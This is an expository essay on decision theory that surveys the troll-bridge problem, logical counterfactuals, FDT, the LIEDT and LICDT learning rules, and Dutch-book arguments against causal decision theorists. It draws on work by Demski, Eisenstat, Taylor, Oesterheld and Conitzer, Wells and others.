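Lewis charged that EDT "commends the ostrich as rational", and an agent that avoids a valid proof because it won't like the conclusion behaves much like that ostrich. Isaacs and Levinstein (2024), who quote Lewis in *Evidential Decision Theory and the Ostrich*, agree with the charge but think that Newcomb's problem, which Lewis used to support it, doesn't establish it.

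Still, an ostrich that got across would be 10 better off than an agent that stayed. Demski objects that the plan leaves out how the agent decides to stop reasoning. If it stops because it has seen where the argument leads, it is too late. An agent that had already derived □B → B would only need to learn that a proof of B exists to conclude B. If the agent stops for some other reason, it needs a general method for reasoning only as far as is useful, and nobody has one. Demski describes the plan as evidential reasoning "within conveniently placed limits".

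The reader suggested making "stop thinking about this" an action that the agent would periodically consider and evaluate by EDT. But an ordinary EDT agent has no expected utilities until its calculations are finished, so the proposal needs an agent that can act on unfinished ones, such as a logical inductor. The agent must also stop early, because the argument against crossing is short, and its early beliefs are unreliable, including those about which thoughts are harmful. If it wrongly avoids a useful line of thought, nothing will correct the mistake.

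A reader also suggested letting the agent undo its thinking. If it found a proof like the one at the bridge, it would restore its earlier beliefs and mark that line of thought as forbidden. The reader saw that an agent that erased all bad news would delude itself, so he or she proposed letting the agent choose its own rule for what to erase.

Demski doubts that erasing works. An agent that restored its earlier state exactly would find the same proof again. If it leaves itself a warning, it may be able to infer what it had found. If it does forget, it may lose something it needed. In his example, a predictor rewards one action and punishes all the others, but only if the agent at some point realizes this arrangement exists. An agent that realizes this and then erases the discovery can still be punished, but no longer knows which action to take.

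## Would causal or other counterfactuals get the agent across?

Supporters of causal decision theory (CDT) can blame the agent's trouble on EDT, because it makes the agent ask what crossing would be a sign of when it should ask what crossing would cause. Sam Eisenstat, who found the bridge argument, originally presented it as an argument for CDT. According to *My Current Take on Counterfactuals*, "CDT" in this argument covers any rule that relies on counterfactuals, whether they are based on physical causes, logic or something else.

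### The line that fails

Suppose we change only line 3 of the code for the agent that weighs probabilities, so that it compares counterfactual expectations instead of conditional ones. Suppose also that these counterfactual expectations are C(U|cross) = 10 and C(U|stay) = 0.

As before, the argument inside PA supposes that the agent crosses and that PA proves B, the sentence "A = cross → U = −10". For an EDT agent, a proof of B lowers the score of crossing to −10, so the agent must have crossed because of line 1, the chicken rule, rather than line 3, and the troll blows up the bridge. For the new agent, a proof of B still lowers the conditional expectation to −10, but line 3 no longer uses that number. The agent may have crossed because it expected 10, and then the troll leaves the bridge alone. A proof of B therefore no longer rules out that the agent crossed for a good reason, so PA can't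 derive □B → B and Löb's theorem doesn't apply.

If PA is sound, it then never proves B, because the agent crosses and gets 10. The conditional expectation of crossing can also stay high, because no proof lowers it. The two expectations differ only in a case that never occurs.

One may still object that the agent would then cross expecting 10, despite having a proof that crossing yields −10. Demski accepts this as necessary for a solution, because the bridge argument applies to any agent whose expectations always follow its proofs. He would say the expectation is logically wrong but not wrong about the world. An agent that had safely crossed many such bridges would have received the 10 it expected every time.

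### Permissive CDT

For a long time Demski was unconvinced, because he didn't see how anyone could say which logical counterfactuals were correct. Eisenstat didn't think anyone needed to, and wanted to treat counterfactuals as subjective beliefs that only have to satisfy a few weak axioms. Probability theory similarly has axioms such as P(not A) = 1 − P(A), but leaves people's starting beliefs up to them. It would have been hard to invent if its founders had first tried to settle what everyone ought to believe.

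Demski calls the minimal version permissive CDT. It adds a basic conditional C(A|B) to the agent's language, meaning that A would hold if B did, and requires that

(C(A|B) and B) → A.

In other words, if B holds, and A would hold if B did, then A holds. Statisticians have a similar requirement, called consistency. As Sjölander explains, an intervention that sets a variable to the value it would have had anyway must leave everything else unchanged. When B is an action, the axiom lets the agent test the counterfactual by taking the action and seeing whether A holds.

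A permissive CDT agent always takes the action with the best counterfactual expectation. It has no chicken rule, since C(A|B) makes sense even when B has probability zero. It has no forced exploration either, and experiments only when it expects the information to be worth what it gives up to get it.

The theory specifies little else. Any further axioms must be weak enough to let a rational agent take both boxes in Newcomb's problem, but Demski doesn't know which ones to add. If counterfactuals had to obey too much ordinary logic, they could become undefinable for actions the agent knows it won't take. He also leaves open which axioms would bring back the failure at the bridge.

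Even the one required axiom has an effect there. Suppose the agent is certain of B and thinks it will cross with probability c. If it crossed, and it was true that it would get 10 by crossing, it would get 10, which B rules out. So it can give "I would get 10 if I crossed" a probability of at most 1 − c. If the only alternative is −10, then C(U|cross) is at most

10(1 − c) − 10c = 10 − 20c.

If c is 0.1, the agent can still expect 8 from crossing, which is enough for it to cross. If c is 0.9, it has to expect at most −8, so it stays. Permissive CDT therefore gets the agent across only if the agent is not too sure, in the hypothetical case, that it will cross, and nothing in the theory guarantees this.

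Learning is also a problem. In Demski's example, a logical inductor repeatedly faces a perfect predictor, with $1 in the small box and either $10 or nothing in the big one. Suppose the inductor gives equal probability to taking one box and taking both. Traders who believe in physical causation value taking one box at $5 and taking both at $6. Traders who believe that the prediction matches the choice value taking one box at $10 and taking both at $1. The second group will be right about whichever action the inductor takes, so one would expect them to get rich.

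But they probably don't. If the agent takes one box and gets $10, the axiom fixes the value of taking one box at 10. The first group, which dominates the market, concludes that taking both would have yielded 11. Nobody will ever see what taking both would have yielded, so traders who bet on 1 have probably lost their money for good. If they had made conditional bets, they would have got a refund.

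Demski considers this pathological. Eisenstat once defended it, arguing that an agent could reasonably believe the predictor fills the big box only when the agent takes one box as an experiment. He later gave up permissive CDT after Demski found a way to make its followers accept losing bets.

### Surgery on programs

One could try to derive counterfactuals from a model of the world instead of leaving them to the agent. Pearl's interventions do this for ordinary causes. For example, in Sjölander's equations for the smoking lesion, an intervention replaces the equation that determines whether Susan smokes and leaves the lesion unchanged.

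Soares and Fallenstein considered doing the same with deterministic programs. Their graph would contain a node for the output of the agent's algorithm and arrows for both logical and causal influence. The agent would set this node to each available policy in turn, work out the downstream effects, and choose the policy with the highest expected utility.

Suppose the agent plays a Prisoner's Dilemma against an opponent that copies its choice 80% of the time and does the opposite otherwise. Each gets 2 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect, while a lone defector gets 3 and the other player gets 0. If the opponent's choice is downstream of the agent's algorithm, then

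cooperating yields 0.8 × 2 + 0.2 × 0 = 1.6

defecting yields 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 3 = 1.4,

so the agent cooperates, whereas a CDT agent would defect.

The graph is hard to draw. An exact copy of the agent's program should be downstream of the agent's choice, but the copy might be in another programming language, or its author might have disguised it. Other programs match the agent's choices without referring to the agent, and other agents may act on a rough model of it. A molecule-by-molecule description of the world doesn't identify which molecules implement which algorithm.

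Ordinary CDT has a milder form of this problem because its graph must represent the action as a single node, even though many transistors produce it. If some choices take so much computing that the machine overheats, a graph without transistors may omit that danger.

Counterfactuals about programs also face a problem in principle, because a deterministic program has only one possible output and supposing a different one contradicts arithmetic. Soares and Fallenstein ask which laws of logic to give up, and how doing so would affect other programs. They aren't sure the question has a good answer.

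Eisenstat's diagnosis left this problem open for the bridge. If the agent cuts the link between its reasoning and its crossing, its opinion of PA doesn't change, and it crosses if it thinks PA is more likely consistent than not. But a general method would have to leave out an arrow from the agent's output to the consistency of PA while including one to the output of a predictor that runs the agent's code, even though both arrows lead to mathematical facts.

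Soares and Fallenstein turned to proofs because a search for proofs needs no graph. The result was the proof-based agent that refuses to cross.

### Functional decision theory

Yudkowsky and Soares (2017), in *Functional Decision Theory*, developed the surgical approach into a rival to both EDT and CDT. Functional decision theory (FDT) is the rule that an agent should choose the best output for its decision function, the mathematical function that turns its beliefs and goals into an action. Where a CDT agent supposes an intervention on its action, an FDT agent supposes one on the function's output, so it maximises

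E(U|do(FDT(P, G) = a)),

where P stands for the agent's beliefs and G for a graph of what depends on what.

The relevant kind of dependence is subjunctive dependence. When two physical systems compute the same function, the behaviour of both depends subjunctively on that function. Two working calculators, one in Paris and one in Tokyo, will both show 7336 for 6288 + 1048, although neither affects the other. If both are pink, that is only a correlation, since buying a green one in Paris would not change the colour of the one in Tokyo.

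In Newcomb's problem, Yudkowsky and Soares assume that the predictor has an accurate model of the agent's decision function, so when an FDT agent imagines a different output, it also imagines a different prediction. With a predictor that is right 99% of the time, taking one box is worth $990,000 and taking both $11,000, so the agent takes one.

The answer depends on how the predictor works. Soares and Levinstein imagine that 99% of blue-eyed people take both boxes and that the predictor looks only at eye colour. A blue-eyed FDT agent who knows this takes both boxes, because the prediction doesn't depend on its decision function.

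The lesion doesn't depend on the decision function either, so an FDT agent smokes. In Yudkowsky and Soares's version, the lesion makes people enjoy smoking, and the agent can't tell whether it has that taste. The agent has the lesion with probability p, and smoking is worth $1,000 to it if it does. Setting the function's output to "smoke" leaves p unchanged, so smoking has an expected value p × $1,000 higher than not smoking. Neal thinks FDT also favours smoking when the lesion affects people's decision rules. If only one relevant instance of the function exists, choosing its output amounts to choosing the action, so FDT and CDT agree.

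Yudkowsky and Soares themselves call the lesion problem "badly confused" and recommend that philosophers abandon it. Still, FDT gives the answer most people want in the lesion problem and agrees with EDT in Newcomb's problem.

The troll is harder to classify because it reacts to how the function reached its output. In the probabilistic version, it checks whether the agent crossed because P(cross) was zero, and computing P(cross) is one of the function's steps. An agent that imagines a different output has to decide whether to imagine different steps as well. If the steps stay the same, P(cross) stays positive, the bridge is safe, and the agent crosses. If the steps have to lead to the new output, the agent needs an account of how they would. An account that followed PA's proofs would have the agent cross because of line 1, so the agent would stay.

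FDT gives no answer to this without a theory of logical counterfactuals. Yudkowsky and Soares wanted an operator that would update an agent's beliefs as if any given logical sentence were true, even a false one, but they couldn't define it. They therefore treat the graph as an input, and say that working it out from observation is perhaps the largest open problem for FDT. Soares and Levinstein add that the theory also needs a measure of similarity between algorithms to handle predictors that only approximate the agent.

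Yudkowsky and Soares are fairly optimistic, because mathematicians reason comfortably about what would follow if an unproved conjecture were false. But for all those mathematicians know, the conjecture is false, whereas an agent that understands its own code may be able to rule out the output it is considering. Some supporters of FDT hope to condition on the function's output instead of intervening on it. If those conditional probabilities were consistent with logic, the bridge argument would presumably apply to them too.

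A supporter of FDT could also reject the problem as unfair. Yudkowsky and Soares accept that a dilemma is unfair if it directly punishes agents for how they decide, and the troll's response depends on why the agent crosses.

### Taylor's two alternatives

Jessica Taylor, in *two alternatives to logical counterfactuals*, argues that there is no good theory of logical counterfactuals. Her example is a robot that learns its source code is A and then takes action X. Later it runs A and confirms that A outputs X in that situation, but it still feels that it could have taken action Y. A logical counterfactual would be a world in which A outputs Y. Anyone who reasons about such a world long enough will reach a contradiction.

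Her first alternative is counterfactual nonrealism, which denies that there is any fact about what would have happened. Before the robot acts, it doesn't know what it will do, so it can choose by asking what follows if it takes X and what follows if it takes Y. Once it knows that it took X, every statement of the form "if I took Y, then Q" is trivially true. This makes it hard for one agent to judge another's choice, because what is still open to one may be settled for the other.

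Proof-based agents work roughly this way, and Taylor acknowledges that spurious proofs are a problem for them. In the comments, Demski raised the bridge as a second problem. Taylor agreed that it affects any approach that relies on the chicken rule, and that nonrealism probably has to rely on it. Demski would prefer nonrealists to use conditional probabilities, but he thinks these also fail at the bridge if they are defined by the ratio formula.

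The second alternative, which Taylor came to prefer, is policy-dependent source code. If the robot had taken Y, its code would have been some other program B, and it would have seen B when it looked. This involves no contradiction, but it does change the past, because the programmers would have to have written B. Taylor thinks this approach makes the chicken rule unnecessary. A proof that A outputs X doesn't stop the robot from considering Y, because if it took Y, it wouldn't be running A.

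Whether the bridge is a problem then depends on the choice of B. The smallest change to A would add an exception that makes it cross in this one situation. But the agent would then cross because of the exception, which a troll could count as a dumb reason. Taylor concedes that many code changes, including special cases like this, are "stupid" in a way that a troll could punish. If B is instead a program that crosses after weighing the risks sensibly, the bridge is safe. Taylor doesn't offer a rule for choosing between these programs and says the theory isn't worked out yet.

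Demski's main objection concerned ordinary learning. Suppose an agent repeatedly chooses between left and right, and has learned that left is better. To evaluate going right, it has to imagine being a program that goes right despite this experience. Some of these programs might contain an exception that makes them go right about one time in ten. If even a few of them are in worlds with enormous rewards, the agent may copy them in the hope of turning out to be one. It would then keep going right about a tenth of the time, however much evidence it had that left was better. Demski admitted that he was guessing at how such an agent would reason.

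Taylor replied that logical counterfactuals are no less strange. The agent must imagine that a program built to find the best action chooses the worse one, and she finds it easier to imagine being a different program. But she compared the case to the smoking lesion and expected her approach to have a lot in common with EDT, since both treat the kind of agent you are as a consequence of what you do. Her approach may therefore still rely largely on evidential reasoning.

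### Learning causal effects by exploring

An agent could also try to learn causal effects by experiment. In a randomised trial, researchers assign the treatment by coin flip, so hidden facts about the patients can't influence who gets it. An agent that explores can treat its exploratory actions as such a trial.

This suggests a causal version of logical inductor decision theory. Both versions take each action occasionally as exploration. Otherwise, the original, evidential version (LIEDT) takes the action with the highest

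E(U|A = a),

and LICDT, the causal rule, takes the action with the highest

E(U|A = a and the agent is exploring).

In the standard tests, LIEDT fails in Newcomb's problem and LICDT fails where a correlation misleads EDT, although one would expect each to do well there.

In the test for LIEDT, the predictor uses the same logical inductor as the agent. If q is the market's probability that the agent will take one box, the predictor puts 10q in the opaque box. Taking one box means giving up 1. LIEDT learns that

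E(U|one box) = 10q − 1

E(U|both boxes) = 10q,

measured relative to the extra 1 from the second box, so it takes both boxes. If it takes one box only when exploring, on 1% of days, q falls to about 0.01 and an ordinary day is worth about 0.1. If it took one box on 99% of days, each of those days would be worth about 8.9.

The LIEDT agent fails because it knows q. Once it knows everything the predictor used, its choice provides no further evidence about the prediction. The tickle defence uses the same reasoning, with Susan's craving in place of the market price.

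The test for LICDT is XOR blackmail, a version of a problem that Soares and Fallenstein introduced. In the usual story, a homeowner hears a rumour that her house has termites. An honest blackmailer who knows whether the rumour is true, and who can predict her perfectly, sends a letter asking for money only if exactly one of two things is true:

- she has no termites and will pay when she gets the letter
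- she has termites and will not pay.

("XOR" is short for "exclusive or", which means one or the other but not both.) Suppose the chance of termites is 1%, the damage would cost 2, and the letter's sender asks for 1. Given that the letter has arrived, paying means there are no termites, so V(pay) = −1 and V(refuse) = −2. An EDT agent pays, although paying doesn't affect whether there are termites.

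An agent that always pays receives the letter whenever it has no termites, and loses an average of 0.99 × 1 + 0.01 × 2 = 1.01. An agent that always refuses receives the letter only when it has termites, and loses an average of 0.02. FDT agents and ordinary CDT agents both refuse, because whether there are termites doesn't depend on what their decision function outputs.

LICDT pays, because whenever it received the letter and explored, there were no termites if it paid and termites if it refused. The blackmailer also foresees the results of exploration, so exploring doesn't remove the correlation. A randomised trial would have the same problem if whoever chose which patients to admit already knew which treatment each would be assigned.

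The two failures come from different kinds of predictor. When the predictor is the same, the two rules are expected to agree:

| | Predictor foresees the action exactly | Predictor knows only what the agent knows |
|---|---|---|
| Newcomb's problem | Both rules take one box | Both rules take both boxes |
| XOR blackmail | Both rules pay | Both rules refuse |

LIEDT ignores predictors that know no more than it does, while LICDT treats better-informed predictors as though its action affected them.

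There is an exception if the agent explores by the threshold rule, taking any action it is nearly certain it won't take, and termites are much rarer than exploration. If such an agent usually paid, almost every letter would come because the agent was about to pay. Seeing a letter would then make it nearly certain that it would pay, so the threshold rule would make it refuse. The blackmailer foresees this and rarely writes. The agent keeps its money, but only because of the threshold rule.

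LIEDT and LICDT provably end up with the same behaviour if utility depends only on the action, this dependence never changes, and no two actions have the same utility. Under these conditions, agents using either rule learn the true value of each action by exploring. The two rules are conjectured to agree more widely, for example when the payoff depends continuously on the action and on the agent's own probabilities. Even if the conjecture is true, a problem may have several stable outcomes, so two particular agents could settle on different ones.

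Every version of the agreement requires an action to have the same result whether or not the agent is exploring. A troll that punishes exploration violates this condition, and the causal rule does worse as a result. At the daily bridge, an LIEDT agent can cross until it finds the argument against crossing. LICDT looks only at its exploratory crossings, all of which ended in an explosion. Once it has learned from them, it stays off the bridge on every ordinary day, and it doesn't need Löb's theorem to reach that decision.

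## Can an agent be exploited if its counterfactuals differ from its conditional expectations?

An agent can cross the troll's bridge if its counterfactual expectation of crossing stays high while a proof lowers its conditional expectation. But in October 2020 Demski published a revised argument that a bookmaker can make a Dutch book, a set of bets that guarantees the bookmaker a profit, against any agent whose counterfactual expectation of an action differs from its conditional expectation, as long as the agent thinks it might take that action.

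Let C(a) be the counterfactual expectation of an action a, however the agent arrives at it, and let V(a) be the conditional expectation, as before.

### A bet bought and sold back

In Susan's decision about whether to smoke, smoking is worth 1 to her and cancer −100, and she starts out 20% confident that she will smoke. If she follows CDT, her counterfactual expectation of smoking is −9.8, while her conditional expectation is −29.4.

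Before she decides, a bookmaker offers her a bet, B, for 2. If she doesn't smoke, B pays nothing. If she smokes, it pays −9.8 − U, where U is her utility apart from any bets. So if she smokes and gets cancer, U is −99 and she receives 89.2. If she smokes and stays healthy, U is 1 and she pays 10.8.

Susan prices this bet by her ordinary probabilities, as anyone would when betting on a future event. Her chance of cancer given that she smokes is 0.304, so B is worth

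0.2 × (0.304 × 89.2 − 0.696 × 10.8) = 0.2 × 19.6 = 3.92,

and she buys it.

While she is deciding whether to smoke, the bookmaker offers to buy B back for 1. Selling is now part of her decision, so she evaluates it by CDT, which puts her chance of cancer at 0.108 whatever she does. If she smokes, B is worth

0.108 × 89.2 − 0.892 × 10.8 = 0,

and if she abstains, it is worth nothing either. She therefore prefers to sell, whichever action she takes. She has paid 2, got 1 back, and no longer holds a bet.

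The same method works for any gap between the two expectations. B pays C(a) − U if C(a) is the higher one, and U − C(a) if it is the lower. B is worth P(a) times the size of the gap before the decision and zero during it, so the bookmaker can sell B beforehand for some small amount 2d and buy it back during the decision for d.

An EDT agent with Susan's beliefs would also buy B. If it abstained, it would sell B back and be 1 poorer. But if it smoked, it would value B at 19.6 and keep it, so it can't foresee that it will want to sell B whether or not it smokes.

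Demski concludes that counterfactual and conditional expectations should agree, but not that agents should use EDT. His conclusion leaves open how an agent should calculate either expectation.

### What the bookmaker needs

The bookmaker sets up the bets using only Susan's own expectations and her probability of smoking, so it needs no inside information. Susan also learns nothing between the two offers. If she had learned something, she might reasonably have sold B in some cases, but she shouldn't have bought a bet she could foresee always wanting to sell.

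The argument needs P(a) to be positive. If an action has probability zero, a bet on it is worth nothing beforehand, and V(a) is undefined. The possible profit also shrinks as P(a) does. With the same gap and a 1% chance of smoking, B would be worth only 0.196. A logical inductor may lose a limited amount to clever traders, so Demski suggests that a realistic agent might keep larger gaps for rarer actions, and keep them longer.

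A causalist can reply that an agent that knows it follows CDT will be certain that it will smoke. Its expectation conditional on smoking then equals its ordinary expectation, which equals the causal one, so there is no difference to exploit with bets. Demski accepts this. For an agent that knows its choice, the argument shows only that supposing something true shouldn't change its expectations.

He replies that realistic agents rarely know their choices for certain, and that CDT is supposed to give good advice to everyone, including people who may not take it. Causalists rely on the same point when they use the smoking lesion against EDT, because someone who was sure to follow EDT might never face the problem as described.

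For actions with probability zero, Demski has a weaker result. Suppose V(a) is defined in some other way, and the bookmaker pays the agent to accept a bet that looks bad by its counterfactuals. If the agent then considers taking a, CDT ranks "take a and pay to cancel the bet" above "take a". But the bookmaker makes money only if the agent does what it was certain it wouldn't do, so this isn't a Dutch book.

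Another objection is that if some actions have positive probability only because the agent is forced to explore, it never chooses whether to sell B on the occasions when it takes them. One reader gave the example of someone who doesn't want to press a button but might press it during a seizure, so she buys insurance against that. Even after she decides not to press it, she would be foolish to sell the insurance, because the seizure could still happen. A theory that distinguishes what she chooses from what her body does can tell her to keep it.

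I think this objection succeeds for agents like that one. Demski answers that the agent may escape the loss, but that CDT, as advice to the agent, still recommends the losing trades. This answer assumes that CDT has to count the seizure as one of the agent's options, but a causalist could treat it as part of the environment.

### Could the offers change the decision?

Demski also assumes that adding the bets doesn't change the agent's probabilities for its actions. Some readers doubted this. Someone who has bought B has a new stake in whether she smokes, so perhaps she should price B by her probability of smoking given that she buys it, which may no longer be 0.2.

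An exchange about an earlier version shows how this can matter. The example was the agent that almost always goes left, and would go right only if a cosmic ray had damaged it. A bookmaker offers the agent 0.5 for going right, but the agent must pay 12 if a ray has hit it. According to the agent's counterfactuals, a ray is unlikely whichever way it goes, so it likes the offer. But the offer may make going right the better choice, and if the agent goes right for the money, that choice is no longer the evidence of damage that the bookmaker was relying on.

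Demski's remedy was to make the prices tiny. The agent first pays a millionth of a unit for a claim to 2 units if it goes right and has been hit. While deciding, it gives up the claim for a tenth of a millionth of a unit. It is still sure to lose nine tenths of a millionth, but that is too little to change which way it goes.

This works unless the agent is almost exactly balanced between two options, in which case even a tiny bet can change its choice. The exception matters because CDT agents can end up balanced in just the cases where their critics want to exploit them. On one account, for example, Paul remains exactly undecided about whether to press the psychopath button. Demski also concedes that different laws of probability might apply to things an agent can influence, though he doesn't know what they would be.

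The usual defence of CDT against multi-stage arguments is that every theory has trouble with them. In *Dutch-Booking CDT* (2019), the first version of his argument, Demski was unsure how much weight a Dutch book deserved, because EDT agents also sometimes make plans they later prefer to abandon. The revised version partly answers this. Suppose payoffs depend only on the actions the agent actually takes, not on what it would have done in other circumstances. An action then affects only the branch of the future in which the agent takes it. Its value in advance is its value at the time of acting multiplied by the probability of reaching that point, so an EDT agent ranks the actions the same way in advance as it does when it acts. Newcomb's original problem meets this condition, but a CDT agent still wishes in advance that it would take one box.

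### A seller who predicts the buyer

Oesterheld and Conitzer (2021), in *Extracting Money from Causal Decision Theorists*, describe a different way to take money from a CDT agent. A seller offers two boxes at $1 each, and the buyer may buy one or neither. The day before, the seller put $3 in each box she predicted he wouldn't buy. Both think her prediction is 75% likely to be right.

Whichever box the buyer chooses has a 25% chance of containing $3, so the expected value of buying is 0.25 × $3 − $1 = −$0.25, and an EDT agent buys nothing.

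A CDT agent uses the probabilities he has before taking his choice into account. Let p₀, p₁ and p₂ be his probabilities that the seller predicted no purchase, the first box and the second box. The first box is full with probability p₀ + p₂ and the second with probability p₀ + p₁. These add up to 1 + p₀, so at least one of them is ½ or more. That box seems to him worth at least $1.50, so he pays $1 for it and loses 25 cents on average.

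To turn this into a sure loss, the seller approaches him on Monday, after making her prediction, and offers to cancel Tuesday's sale for $0.20. On Monday he treats his choice on Tuesday like any other future event and expects to lose $0.25 from it. So he pays the $0.20, although he could have kept all his money by declining both offers.

Demski's bookmaker exploits the same change of perspective. The agent treats its later action as evidence beforehand, but not while choosing. Demski's argument requires only that the agent's counterfactual and conditional expectations differ, whereas Oesterheld and Conitzer's requires a predictor. But their buyer can lose money on average in a single decision, without a second offer.

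The buyer can avoid exploitation by being unpredictable, but only if he is completely unpredictable. If the seller is right 55% of the time, she can fill the boxes with any amount between $2 and about $2.22 and still profit. Oesterheld and Conitzer mention an online rock-paper-scissors program that had won 61% more often than it lost over about 2.2 million rounds, and someone who has the code of a deterministic program can predict it perfectly. Tossing a coin would protect the buyer from the original scheme, but CDT never strictly prefers the coin to buying the box that looks better. The seller could also empty both boxes if she saw him toss a coin.

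On Tuesday, he might instead follow the plan he would have committed to on Monday. That prevents the sure loss, but it makes no difference if Tuesday's sale is the only decision. It also has odd effects in other cases. Suppose he decides on Thursday whether to eat a peppermint, a predictor scans his brain on Friday, and he faces Newcomb's boxes on Saturday. If he follows the plan he would have preferred on Thursday, he takes one box, but only because he had a decision to make about the peppermint before the scan.

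Oesterheld and Conitzer consider a more promising change, in which the buyer has several probability distributions instead of one. On some of them the first box is probably empty, and on others the second box is. If he judges each purchase by the distribution that makes it look worst, he buys neither box. He would still take both boxes in Newcomb's problem, because doing so gets him $1,000 more on every distribution. So their example is a serious problem for standard CDT but doesn't by itself refute two-boxing.

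Risk aversion might also help the buyer avoid exploitation. Solomon (2025), in *Risk-averse Causalists aren’t so easily frustrated*, discusses a similar case by Jack Spencer and Ian Wells, in which CDT seems to recommend a gamble over a safe option, and shows that it does so only for risk-neutral agents. In the two-box case, though, the buyer would have to be quite risk-averse. A seller who is right 75% of the time can put almost $4 in the boxes and still profit, so the buyer would have to turn down what they see as an even chance of gaining almost $3 or losing $1.

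### When evidentialists lose

EDT agents can be exploited too. In *Equal Opportunity and Newcomb's Problem*, Wells describes a case in which they end up poorer than CDT agents, even though nobody has rewarded the CDT agents in advance.

A fair coin decides whether a box contains a check for $6,000 or an invoice for $4,000. You will get the box either way, and you choose only whether to pay $3,000 for it or take it for free. Paying gains you nothing. After the coin toss, a predictor guesses whether you will pay, and sets a light. The light is on if the box has the check and the predictor expects you to take it for free. It is off if the box has the invoice and the predictor expects you to pay. Otherwise the predictor tosses another fair coin to set the light. You may look at the light before choosing, or pay $2,000 to choose without looking.

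Suppose the predictor is always right and the light is on. If you pay for the box, the predictor expected that, and the light would have been off if the box had held the invoice. So the box has the check, and you gain $3,000. If you take it for free, the check is only twice as likely as the invoice. The same reasoning gives the values when the light is off:

| | Pay $3,000 | Take it for free |
|---|---|---|
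| Light on | $3,000 | $2,667 |
| Light off | −$3,667 | −$4,000 |

An EDT agent that looks will therefore pay for the box whatever it sees. Before looking, it knows this and expects that policy to lose $2,000 on average. So it spends $2,000 to avoid the light, then takes the box for free, and loses $1,000 on average overall. A CDT agent looks, takes the box for free, and gains $1,000 on average.

In Newcomb's problem, two-boxers could attribute one-boxers' greater wealth to the better boxes the predictor had given them. Wells argues that EDT's defenders can't make the same reply here, because the fair coin gives everyone the same chance of the check. In *Equal Opportunities in Newcomb’s Problem and Elsewhere*, Ahmed rejects this argument. He finds that Wells's description fits four different decision problems, and holds that EDT agents do at least as well as CDT agents in each, though usually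 with better opportunities. He also offers a case in which CDT agents have the same opportunities as EDT agents but do worse.

Wells's case isn't a Dutch book, since an EDT agent that finds the check still makes a net gain of $4,000. Demski showed that EDT agents stick to their plans under a condition that this case doesn't meet, because the prediction affects what the agent sees before it acts. Still, the agent pays $2,000 to protect itself from its own later choice, much as Oesterheld and Conitzer's buyer pays 20 cents.

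Some EDT agents are also vulnerable to true Dutch books. These involve the Sleeping Beauty problem, in which someone wakes once or twice, depending on a coin toss, without remembering any earlier waking. "Thirders" think she should assign heads a probability of one third on waking, and "halfers" think one half. *A Dutch book for CDT thirders* (2020) describes sure losses for thirders who follow CDT, and adds that earlier work had found them for CDT halfers and EDT thirders. According to these results, CDT leads to sure loss with either probability, while EDT avoids it only with one half. The suggested reason is that CDT lets outcomes the agent knows to be impossible affect its choice.

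### An estimate that nobody tests

One reason to want counterfactuals that agree with conditional expectations is to avoid losing bets. Demski's other reason is that an agent may otherwise fail to learn from experience. His example is the repeated Newcomb's problem with $1 in the small box and $10 or nothing in the big one. There, traders who believe in physical causation seem to keep control of the market.

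Let p be the agent's probability that it will take one box. The physical hypothesis, which those traders back, values

one box at 10p

both boxes at 1 + 10p.

The rival hypothesis values one box at 10 and both boxes at 1, whatever p is.

If the agent can predict its choice, the hypotheses agree about the action it takes. When p is 0, for instance, taking both boxes has a value of 1 under both. They disagree only about actions the agent won't take, so the result can't show which hypothesis is right. Only a round in which the agent is undecided seems able to do that.

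But once the agent has acted, it knows its choice, and p becomes 1 or 0. If it took one box, its physical estimate for taking both rises to $11, which it never gets to test. If it took both, its physical estimate for taking one falls to $0. Either way, the agent concludes that taking both boxes was better by $1.

Demski hasn't proved that traders who back the rival hypothesis must lose. In the discussion of his post, a reader argued that the price of the untaken option might not change, which would let those traders win. Demski replied that he had tried and failed to show that the physical hypothesis must eventually lose.

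A bookmaker could exploit the same agent whenever it was undecided. At p = ½, for example, the agent's counterfactual expectation of U given one-boxing is 5, and its conditional expectation is 10. A bet that pays U − 5 if the agent takes one box is therefore worth 2.5 to it beforehand and nothing while it is choosing.

### Agreement in reality, disagreement in the hypothetical

Demski argues that counterfactual expectations should equal conditional ones, but also, from the bridge, that an agent shouldn't calculate counterfactual expectations from its conditional probabilities. *My Current Take on Counterfactuals* proposes to satisfy both arguments by requiring the two kinds of expectation to match in situations that really arise, but not in the hypothetical situation that the bridge proof considers.

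Suppose that at the bridge, the agent's counterfactual and conditional expectations are both 10 for crossing and 0 for staying. No bookmaker can exploit the agent, because the two kinds of expectation are equal. Now suppose the counterfactual expectation for crossing stays at 10 even in the hypothetical where PA proves B, the sentence that crossing yields −10. The agent could then still cross for a good reason, which blocks the bridge proof. The counterfactual and conditional expectations therefore differ only in a case that never arises.

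A bookmaker could take the agent's money in that case, but the loss never comes about either.

So far this only shows that suitable expectations exist. A reader of the post asked where the counterfactual value of 10 should come from, since an agent that can't revise it doesn't reason well. Demski answered that it should come from experience. An agent that has crossed safely many times should expect to cross safely again.

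He calls the theory he wants restrictive counterfactual decision theory, or RCDT. It would constrain counterfactuals more than permissive CDT does, enough to make them approach the conditional expectations over time, at least where the agent gets good feedback. But the constraints must not force the two to be equal at every moment, or let a proof that crossing is bad determine the counterfactual value of crossing.

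Demski expects a patient agent to close most gaps between its counterfactual and conditional expectations by itself. If the two keep differing for some action, the agent can learn something valuable by trying that action, unless it fears a disaster. This is a conjecture, and it doesn't cover an agent that believes the physical hypothesis in the repeated Newcomb's problem, because that agent sees nothing to gain from trying the action.

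If RCDT kept permissive CDT's axiom, it would also inherit a difficulty from that theory. In the hypothetical, the agent could then cross only if it were less than 50% sure that it would cross.

### A troll that punishes the mismatch

The proposal depends on a difference between an agent's counterfactual and conditional expectations of crossing, so a new troll could blow up the bridge whenever the agent crosses while those expectations differ.

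The earlier proof then works again. Suppose PA proves B and the agent crosses. Because the agent respects logic, its conditional expectation of crossing is −10. It crosses only if its counterfactual expectation is above 0, so the two expectations differ, the troll strikes, and B is true. By Löb's theorem, PA proves B. This time the agent really faces a choice between staying and being blown up.

Demski regards this troll as harmless to his proposal, because it leaves nobody a safe way across, and staying is then the right answer.

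His case is less clear, however, by his own standard for a fair troll. He thinks a troll should punish reasoning that the theory's supporters would call bad, and he argues from betting that a mismatch between the two expectations is bad. He can reply that expecting 10 from crossing is as good a reason to cross as there could be. But a supporter of RCDT then has to explain why a mismatch is a fault when the agent faces a bookmaker but not when it faces a troll.

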